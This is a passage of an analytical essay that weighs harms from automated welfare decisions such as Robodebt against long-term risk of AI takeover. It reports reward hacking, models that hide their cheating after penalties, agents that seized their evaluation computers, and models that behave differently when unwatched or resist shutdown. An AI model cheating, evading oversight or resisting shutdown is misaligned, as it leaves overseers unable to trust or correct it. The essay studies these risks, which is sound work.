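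Other comparisons favour people or show little difference. In Wisconsin, the judge imposed unnecessary bail less often than a simple risk score would have. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (2020) describes an earlier experiment in which 400 people recruited online each read short descriptions of 50 defendants and predicted who would reoffend. They were right 62% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS. When the 2020 study repeated the test with other data, the algorithms did better than people, especially when people were not told immediately whether each answer was right. Judges rarely get such feedback. Neither people nor algorithms do better in every setting, so an agency still has to compare its own program with its own officials.

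### What people want

Whether people prefer a human decision depends on the task. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) describes a 2018 American experiment in which participants thought algorithms and human managers were about equally fair at assigning work and setting schedules. They thought algorithms were less fair at hiring and evaluating employees, partly because they found being evaluated by a machine dehumanising.

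Psychologists have found both *algorithm aversion* and its opposite, *algorithm appreciation*. In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues found that people who watched an algorithm make forecasts became less willing to rely on it, even when they saw it do better than a human. Participants seemed to forgive a person's mistakes more easily than the algorithm's. In a later study by the same team, people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts slightly. But in experiments that Jennifer Logg and colleagues published in 2019, people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm.

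Those participants were choosing an adviser, but benefit claimants cannot choose who decides their case. In *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants and non-claimants*, Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025) asked 3,249 people in the United States and Britain about using AI to allocate welfare benefits. The public generally accepted slightly less accurate decisions if they were faster, but claimants were less willing to do so. Non-claimants overestimated how willing claimants would be, even when they were paid to guess correctly. A government that relied on a national average would therefore misjudge the views of the people its system affects most.

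The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* reports that many of the British participants preferred human caseworkers even if AI was just as fast and accurate. Telling people that they could appeal to a human raised their trust slightly but changed their overall view very little. For these people, at least, being able to appeal to a human is a poor substitute for having a human make the original decision.

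The Regulatory Review article suggests the preference for human decision-makers may fade, and Huq thinks our children may find machine decisions ordinary. They may be right, but people also get used to treatment they have good reason to resent, so the objection to machine decisions could fade even if it is valid.

These preferences are also fairly easy to hold when the official and the program are equally accurate. A claimant who would choose the official in that case might change her mind if the official were three times as likely as the program to be wrong.

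### A program that errs in 2% of cases and officials who err in 6%

Suppose 10,000 people claim a benefit and 8,000 of them qualify. A program gets 2% of cases wrong and officials get 6% wrong. Each error rate is the same for people who qualify and people who don't. The agency could also let the program approve claims but have an official hear everyone the program would refuse. The numbers in the table are rounded to whole people.

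| Who decides | Qualified people refused | Unqualified people paid | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program alone | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Officials alone | 480 | 120 | 600 |
| Program, with officials hearing all refusals afresh | 10 | 158 | 168 |
| The same, but officials correct only half of the wrongful refusals | 80 | 158 | 238 |

If everyone had a right to have an official decide their claim, another 320 qualified people would go without their benefit. Any of them could complain that the agency had an official decide her claim when it had a better program. Someone who defends the right on grounds of dignity must either accept this result or settle for a narrower right.

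The narrower right would require an official to hear the 2,120 people the program would refuse, before they lose anything. This produces fewer mistakes than the program alone, even though officials are less accurate. They correct about 150 of the program's 160 wrongful refusals and wrongly pay about 118 of the other 1,960 people. The total number of mistakes falls as long as officials err in fewer than about 7.5% of these hearings.

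That result assumes that officials judge each case afresh. If the program's recommendation sways them and they correct only half of the wrongful refusals, the total rises to 238. Fewer qualified people go without their benefit, but Huq could argue that the hearings had made the system less accurate. If people had to request a hearing and only a quarter did so, about 122 qualified people would still go without, even if officials judged each case afresh.

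Under Huq's approach, the agency would have to show that the 2% error rate is accurate and that the errors do not fall mainly on one group. It would need to audit a sample of live decisions. If it treated officials' past decisions as the right answers, the 2% would measure how often the program disagreed with officials, including in cases where the officials were wrong. On Huq's reasoning, the agency should add hearings only if they reduced mistakes overall, or perhaps if wrongful refusals did much more harm than wrongful payments.

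Letting people apply again could also change his answer. If all 480 people whom officials wrongly refused applied again to a different official, and the officials' mistakes were independent, only about 29 would be refused twice. The program would refuse the same 160 people every time unless their data changed. Claimants would then have a good reason to want a second decider, though it could be a different program.

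Other facts should weaken the dignity argument for human decisions. If officials took ten weeks to hold a hearing, qualified people might go hungry while they waited. If most claimants found the interviews humiliating and preferred to have the program decide, the agency would have little reason to require an interview, though it could still offer one to anyone who asked.

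## How the concern compares with long-term AI risk

Some AI researchers fear that AI poses an *existential risk*, a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. Either outcome could mean that people no longer run Ruth Adler's agency, though any argument about who should hear her case assumes they will. A regulator who spends the year on fraud scores may be working on the wrong problem if that risk is high and near. If it is negligible, the warnings may be drawing help away from people like Ruth.

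### The dispute since 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Elon Musk and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio were among more than 2,000 early signatories. The letter cited a 2021 paper known as "Stochastic Parrots", but the researchers who wrote the paper rejected the letter within days.

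They replied through the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR, 2023), agreeing with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but objecting that it focused on imaginary "powerful digital minds" and addressed none of the harms companies were already doing. They listed exploited workers, data theft, a flood of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. They called for laws that make companies disclose their training data and hold them responsible for what their systems produce. They also wanted gig workers, and immigrants facing "digital border walls", to have a say. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender came closer to Ruth's case in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, which lists wrongful arrests and routine discrimination in housing and criminal justice.

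In May 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic joined hundreds of academics in signing the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) added that it was also crucial to address the harm AI was already doing.

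In June, the editors of *Nature* objected in an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". According to *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025), the editorial's two main complaints are that doomsday talk encourages nations to race each other, which suits technology companies, and that it lets a small group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion of regulation. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) asked why the industry leaders among the signatories were not shutting down their data centres if they believed that existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone.

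### What each side has in its favour

Those who put present harms first can point to identifiable victims. Madeleine Masterton and Deanna Amato had lawyers and payslips, and a court could establish what the department had done to them. The remedies are also fairly well understood. An agency can phone a claimant before it stops her payments, count how many mistakes this catches, and change the procedure if it catches too few. Nobody can test safeguards against human extinction in this way.

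Critics who focus on present harms also distrust the AI companies that warn of catastrophe. They argue that these warnings make the companies' products seem powerful, which attracts investment, and that debating future machines leaves less time to examine what existing software has already done. The science writer Philip Ball argues in Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the AI industry has set the terms of the debate and that the public treats insiders, both boosters and doomers, as the only experts. Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the "Stochastic Parrots" paper, said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that ignoring active harms "is a privilege that some of us don't have".

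Suspicion of motives gives the argument only limited support, because a company may profit from a warning that is true. Many of the 2023 signatories had no company to promote, and some of the most forceful recent warnings have come with demands that the companies slow down.

The philosopher Huw Price gives the best argument for taking long-term risk seriously. Australia's refunds to Robodebt victims were late and incomplete, but after human extinction no court could order a remedy and no inquiry could learn from what happened. In *Big bang, low bar*, Price (2024) draws a rule from ordinary safety work: the worse a possible disaster, the less likely it has to be before one can safely ignore it. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, killing seven people, managers were aiming for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while engineers put the real figure at about 1 in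 100. For a technology that might kill everyone, Price suggests a rough limit of one in ten million, about the rate of serious accidents per airline flight. On this view, anyone who wants to set the risk aside needs very strong evidence that it is tiny, and *Nature* did not have such evidence.

Price's rule is hard to dispute as a reason for taking long-term AI risk seriously. It does not imply that a government should neglect wrongful debts, and Price wants a single research community that works on both long-term risk and present-day harms.

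### Is the catastrophe speculative?

In 2023 critics could call an AI takeover speculative and meet little disagreement, but that description is now disputed. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned on X that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who works on safety at Anthropic, agreed and put the chance above 10% within ten years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Will ‘Coxon Day’ save us from AI destruction?* (2026).

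Paul Christiano, who helped invent the training method that made ChatGPT possible and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, gave a more detailed warning in November. In lectures reprinted in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he sees "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". By takeover he means that AI systems pursue their own goals and decide what happens on Earth, and that people trying to stop them would be as helpless as one person against the US military.

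Christiano's argument starts with how models are trained. Companies reward models for high scores, and models increasingly cheat to get them. When developers penalise cheating, the models sometimes learn to hide it better. In one OpenAI test, AI agents took over the computers running their evaluation. Christiano also expects AI to speed up AI research. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports his example of a benchmark of freelance jobs that take about ten hours. AI systems did under 2% of them acceptably a year earlier and about 40% by November.

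The cheating and the rising scores have been observed, but the step from an agent that seizes a test cluster to one that overpowers a government is still a prediction, as Christiano acknowledges. He has no quantitative model and calls any figure a subjective opinion. In September he estimated a 4% chance of a catastrophic loss of control within one year and a 15% chance within three. He thinks building AI as fast as possible would make the chance of a takeover roughly 50%.

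Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the main sceptical view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. By "normal" they mean that AI is a world-changing technology like electricity or the internet, rather than a rival species. Much of their case is that institutions take years to put new AI capabilities to use, because companies have to build products, reorganise work and satisfy regulators. Robodebt gives their view some support, since its software was far simpler than anything in the laboratories at the time.

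Slow adoption is a weaker defence against misuse. In their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan accept that an attacker does not need to wait for a company to reorganise. For those risks, they rely instead on the claim that society can strengthen its defences. The essay *AI is not normal technology* argues that events have already overtaken, or will soon overtake, some of their predictions about forecasting and persuasion.

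Other sceptics object to the timing or the mechanism. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, accepts that AI has many real risks but considers extinction by 2030 a fantasy. Live Science's *We're not about to awaken an evil digital god* points out that AI needs electricity, cooling, chips and technicians, so in most scenarios people could stop a dangerous system by cutting its power. Christiano explains in part of his second lecture why this is harder than it sounds. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, thinks a responsible sceptic can doubt the speed and scale of the predicted change but cannot dismiss the view, since many well-informed people hold it.

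"Uncertain" therefore seems a fairer word than "speculative", which suggests that nobody has any relevant evidence. The sceptics are also making a forecast, because they expect institutions to adopt AI slowly enough to control it, and nobody has observed that yet either.

Experts' concerns are spread across many AI risks rather than split neatly between two camps. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 272 experts, who were asked which three of 24 kinds of AI risk concerned them most for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with only 26.8%, followed by centralised power with 23.5%. Dangerous capabilities and the loss of a shared sense of what is real each got 21.6%.

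### Whether one concern crowds out the other

Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, writes that safety fears "completely hijacked" talk about AI policy in September 2026. Those fears were prominent in the news that month, but more talk about extinction does not necessarily mean less concern about discrimination, and political scientists have tested whether it does.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in total for *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They randomly assigned participants to read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity, about its present harms or about its benefits. A control group read none. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were and how much they would matter. The table shows how the headlines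 about AI as a threat to humanity changed ratings of present harms, compared with the control group. If such headlines distract people, the numbers should be negative.

| Experiment (2024) | Participants | Capability (1–5 scale) | Likelihood (1–10) | Impact (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | 3,000, US | +0.18 | – | – |
| May | 3,000, US and UK | – | +0.36 | −0.42 |
| June | 4,800, US | +0.12 | +0.07 | +0.11 |

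Most of the numbers are positive, but only the first remained statistically significant after a correction for testing many hypotheses. The one negative number, −0.42, narrowly missed significance after the same correction, and the larger June experiment did not reproduce it. Extinction headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, but people in every group still rated AI as more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and thought present harms were more likely.

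This is good evidence against a simple version of the distraction argument, in which frightened readers stop caring about bias. It cannot settle the version that matters most to Ruth, because a participant can rate both risks eight out of ten, while a minister with one free afternoon has to choose which meeting to attend. Five headlines read just before a questionnaire may also affect people differently from years of news. Hoes and Gilardi did not measure funding, laws passed or officials' time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats these questions as open, and cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential agendas can obscure documented harms.

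The evidence on laws and funding is patchy, but most of it does not suggest that concern about long-term risk is crowding out work on present harms. President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023, which came months after the extinction statement, covered discrimination, privacy and fraud as well as dangerous capabilities. Britain's AI Safety Summit that November fits the distraction argument better, since three of its four discussions of risk were about catastrophes. The organisers said that other bodies were already dealing with bias and misinformation. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software, US$1.33 million over three years, up from a 2021 grant of US$570,000 over five years.

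Work on automated decisions also continued in the autumn of 2026. *AI 185 preference cascade* records that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed an outright ban on superintelligence in the week of Coxon's resignation. Over the next three months, Australia's Ombudsman published his criticism of the aged care algorithm and Colorado adopted its rules on human review. Both were under way before Coxon resigned, so they are weak evidence. A better test would be to compare the hours that parliamentary committees and regulators spent on each subject before and after September, but nobody seems to have done this. Nobody knows how much money the Algorithmic Justice League would have received if nobody had discussed extinction.

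Narayanan once accepted the distraction argument but has since said he was wrong, because campaigners on the two issues have often helped each other without intending to. The Centre for Future Generations' *From catastrophic to concrete* suggests one reason. Messages about extinction have not kept the public engaged for long, while concern rises when people hear about harms close to their own lives, such as losing a job. Campaigners against catastrophic risk may therefore need cases like Robodebt to keep the public engaged.

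Critics can still point to Musk. He signed the pause letter in 2023, and in 2026 his company xAI sued to block Colorado's AI law, which would have protected people refused loans and jobs. This fits the view that companies find it easier to voice fear of future machines than to accept duties towards people today. But xAI would have had a commercial reason to oppose the law even if nobody had ever worried about extinction.

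### Comparing the numbers

Robodebt affected roughly 450,000 people, taking a figure within the range of published estimates. About 8 billion people are alive. If one counts only heads, a certain harm to 450,000 equals a chance *p* of harm to everyone when

p × 8,000,000,000 = 450,000

which gives *p* = 0.0056%, or about one in 18,000. Any larger chance of catastrophe means a larger expected number of people harmed.

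| Chance of harm to everyone | Expected number harmed |
|---|---|
| 0.0056% | 450,000 |
| 0.1% | 8 million |
| 4% (Christiano, within one year) | 320 million |
| 15% (Christiano, within three years) | 1.2 billion |

The last two rows count everybody as a victim if AI takes control, which seems fair, though Christiano does not claim that everybody would die.

Accounting for severity shifts the comparison further toward long-term risk, because most Robodebt victims lost money and slept badly, while some catastrophes would kill people. If a death is 1,000 times as bad as a wrongful debt, the break-even chance of extinction falls to about one in 18 million. Counting people who would otherwise have been born lowers it further. But Robodebt was only one scheme. A hundred schemes of its size would affect 45 million people and, again ignoring severity, raise the break-even chance to 0.56%.

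The probabilities are much less certain than the arithmetic. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* ridicules AI researchers for exchanging extinction odds that they have no framework to calculate. Price replies that people who manage risks often have to use rough expert judgements, since doing nothing is also a choice. Even a reader who gives Christiano only one chance in ten of being right about his 15%, and otherwise sees no risk, would arrive at an estimate of 1.5%, which still means 120 million people.

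A well-known weakness of that reasoning is that anyone who lets huge stakes outweigh tiny probabilities can be persuaded to do almost anything. In the puzzle called *Pascal's mugging*, a stranger demands your wallet and promises a reward so vast that even a minute chance of getting it seems to justify handing the wallet over. Price thinks this objection does not apply to AI because experts give probabilities that are far from tiny. It would apply to someone who defended a policy only by pointing to a one-in-a-billion chance.

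The size of a risk is also a poor guide to what an extra million dollars would achieve. A law requiring a phone call before any benefit stops might spare 405,000 of the 450,000. To spare as many on average, a safety programme of the same cost would have to lower the chance of catastrophe by about 0.005 percentage points. If the risk is 15%, that is a reduction of only one part in 3,000, but a programme that might backfire could still fall short. Suppose it has a 60% chance of lowering the risk by 0.01 points and a 40% chance of raising it by as much, perhaps because it intensifies competition between companies. Its expected benefit is then 0.002 points, or 160,000 people, which is fewer than the phone calls would spare. An agency can also check whether the calls worked, but nobody could tell whether the programme had changed the risk.

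Finally, the total does not show who is harmed. Everyone shares the risk of extinction, but people on benefits, in insecure jobs or in poorer countries suffer most of the present harms. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* makes this complaint for poorer countries, and quotes an earlier argument that wealthy countries minimise future suffering "while remaining ignorant of actual suffering". A person can also have a claim that does not depend on totals. If Ruth's agency owes her money, it cannot keep the money because a laboratory would spend it better. A legislature has more freedom when it divides next year's research budget, and should give the large numbers considerable weight.

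### How present harms might become a catastrophe

Some researchers see no need to choose between the two concerns. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) quotes an AI expert who thinks people wrongly expect catastrophe to come from rogue AI instead of "slow structural harms to society that accumulate". *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) examines how existing AI could worsen older dangers to humanity.

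Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher who signed the extinction statement, distinguishes two paths to catastrophe. On the *decisive* path, a superintelligent system causes a sudden disaster. On the *accumulative* path, many lesser harms, such as manipulation, surveillance, insecurity and lost trust, worsen one another and weaken society until it collapses under a shock it would once have survived.

A hypothetical example shows how much the weakening could matter. Suppose a country faces one grave crisis every decade. If its institutions are healthy and it has a 99% chance of recovering from each crisis, its chance of failing at least once in 50 years is about 5%. If people stop trusting officials and courts, and the chance of recovery falls to 90%, the chance of failing at least once rises to about 41%. One wrongful debt would not cause such a failure, but a hundred scandals like Robodebt might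 help lower the chance of recovery.

It is hard to show that present-day harms such as the loss of human choice would lead to an existential catastrophe. Countries have survived civil wars and corrupt governments, and even a country's collapse falls far short of human extinction. Critics may also worry that "existential risk" will stop being a useful term if it covers every serious social problem. Kasirzadeh's account makes most sense as a claim about resilience. Researchers could test that claim on smaller crises, for instance by checking whether people wronged by one government program ignored official advice in the next emergency.

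Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe a different slow route in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), one that needs neither a sudden shock nor a rebellious machine:

1. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers.
2. AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute in these roles, and competition pushes institutions to use it.
3. Institutions that need people less have less reason to listen to them. A strike achieves little if nobody needed the strikers.
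4. The losses spread. Companies with few human workers lobby governments, and governments that tax AI companies depend less on ordinary voters.
5. Eventually people can no longer reverse the change, because they have lost the means of doing so.

Robodebt illustrates the early steps, because the department could pursue far more people once it no longer needed officers to read the files. The freelancers each adopted an agent because the others had one, which shows that competition can push people to use agents even when nobody gains.

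Robodebt is much weaker evidence for the last step, because tribunal members and a court could still reject the debts, and did. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that AI could in time replace the tribunal members and advise the ministers as well, but that prediction is about systems much more capable than the department's.

The argument has other gaps. If people have capable AI assistants that are loyal to them, the assistants might warn them and help them organise before it is too late. That would work only if people acted together, because an assistant advising only the tenth freelancer would tell her to get an agent. Owners of AI companies might also keep their power while everyone else lost theirs, which would be terrible but would still leave a few humans in control. And almost any new use of AI can look like an early sign of the process, so the claim needs a measure, such as the share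 of decisions that a citizen can still get a person to reverse.

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that institutions adopt AI slowly, people have more time to notice the loss of choice and resist it. But slow changes are also easier to get used to. Someone who lets an assistant choose his insurance, for example, may come to accept no longer making that decision himself.

### Which remedies serve both concerns

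In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, Brauner and Chan argue that addressing AI's current problems could help prevent extinction threats. Some remedies could help in this way, but others plainly would not.

| Safeguard | Would it help Ruth? | Would it reduce the risk of a takeover? |
|---|---|---|
| A hearing before payments stop | Yes | No |
| Audits of errors by group | Perhaps | Hardly |
| Outside inspection, with published results | Yes | Yes |
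| Staff who can stop a system and do its work | Yes | Yes, unless the system can resist |
| Protecting powerful models from theft | No | Yes |
| A pause in training more powerful models | No | Probably, if companies obeyed it |

Someone who cares about both problems has to support separate remedies for them. A pause in AI development would have done nothing to prevent Robodebt, because the scheme's central calculation was simple division, and even a perfect appeals system for welfare claimants would not stop an AI from copying itself out of a laboratory.

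The two concerns overlap most clearly on inspection. In both cases, it would help if outsiders had the right to examine the systems and publish what they find. The Houston teachers could not check their scores because a company kept its method secret. Christiano complains that AI companies hold the key information about how fast their models are improving, and his third lecture calls for transparency and shared safety standards. But an inspector concerned with present harms would check whether a program wrongly accuses casual workers, while one concerned with long-term risk would check whether a model behaves differently when its inputs suggest nobody is watching.

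Human oversight has similar weaknesses with today's decision-making programs and with advanced AI. Officials often miss a program's mistakes even when they have time to look for them. According to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), Christiano expects that people will soon find large parts of AI development extremely hard to follow and will need AI to check AI. An AI laboratory, like a benefits agency, can plant known errors to see whether its overseers catch them. The laboratory will learn less from this, because an advanced model, unlike a fraud program, might recognise the test and behave better during it.

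An agency that keeps enough trained staff to work without its software can switch the software off when it fails. If many institutions did the same, a dangerous AI system would be easier to shut down, because hospitals and banks could keep working. But each institution would have to keep paying those staff.

Some remedies for long-term risk conflict with efforts to reduce present-day harms. When companies closely guard their most powerful models, the models are harder to steal but also harder for independent researchers to test for bias. If only a few licensed companies may build advanced AI, a government has fewer laboratories to watch, but those companies gain the concentrated power that "Stochastic Parrots" warns about.

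Kapoor and Narayanan raise a broader objection to emergency measures. They call a government intervention *extraordinary* to the extent that it acts on harms that have not happened, restricts people who are not responsible for them, and bypasses ordinary lawmaking. They accept that precaution is sometimes justified but require a stronger case for it. They also doubt that limiting who can build advanced AI would work for long, because it has no physical bottleneck like enriched uranium and rivals can catch up within months. They would rather spread defences across society, which takes competent regulators and ordinary legislation that would also help Ruth.

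Christiano would probably answer that this takes longer than three years. If a takeover could happen that soon, evidence of harm may come too late to act on, and a temporary slowdown would give people time to build the defences Kapoor and Narayanan want. They disagree about remedies mostly because they disagree about timing.

Even when the two concerns share a remedy, work on both requires the same staff. A government with 20 engineers who can analyze how an AI model works has to decide how many to send to AI laboratories and how many to the benefits agency. Hiring more engineers would ease the conflict, as would giving simpler work, such as checking a formula like Robodebt's, to people with no expertise in AI.
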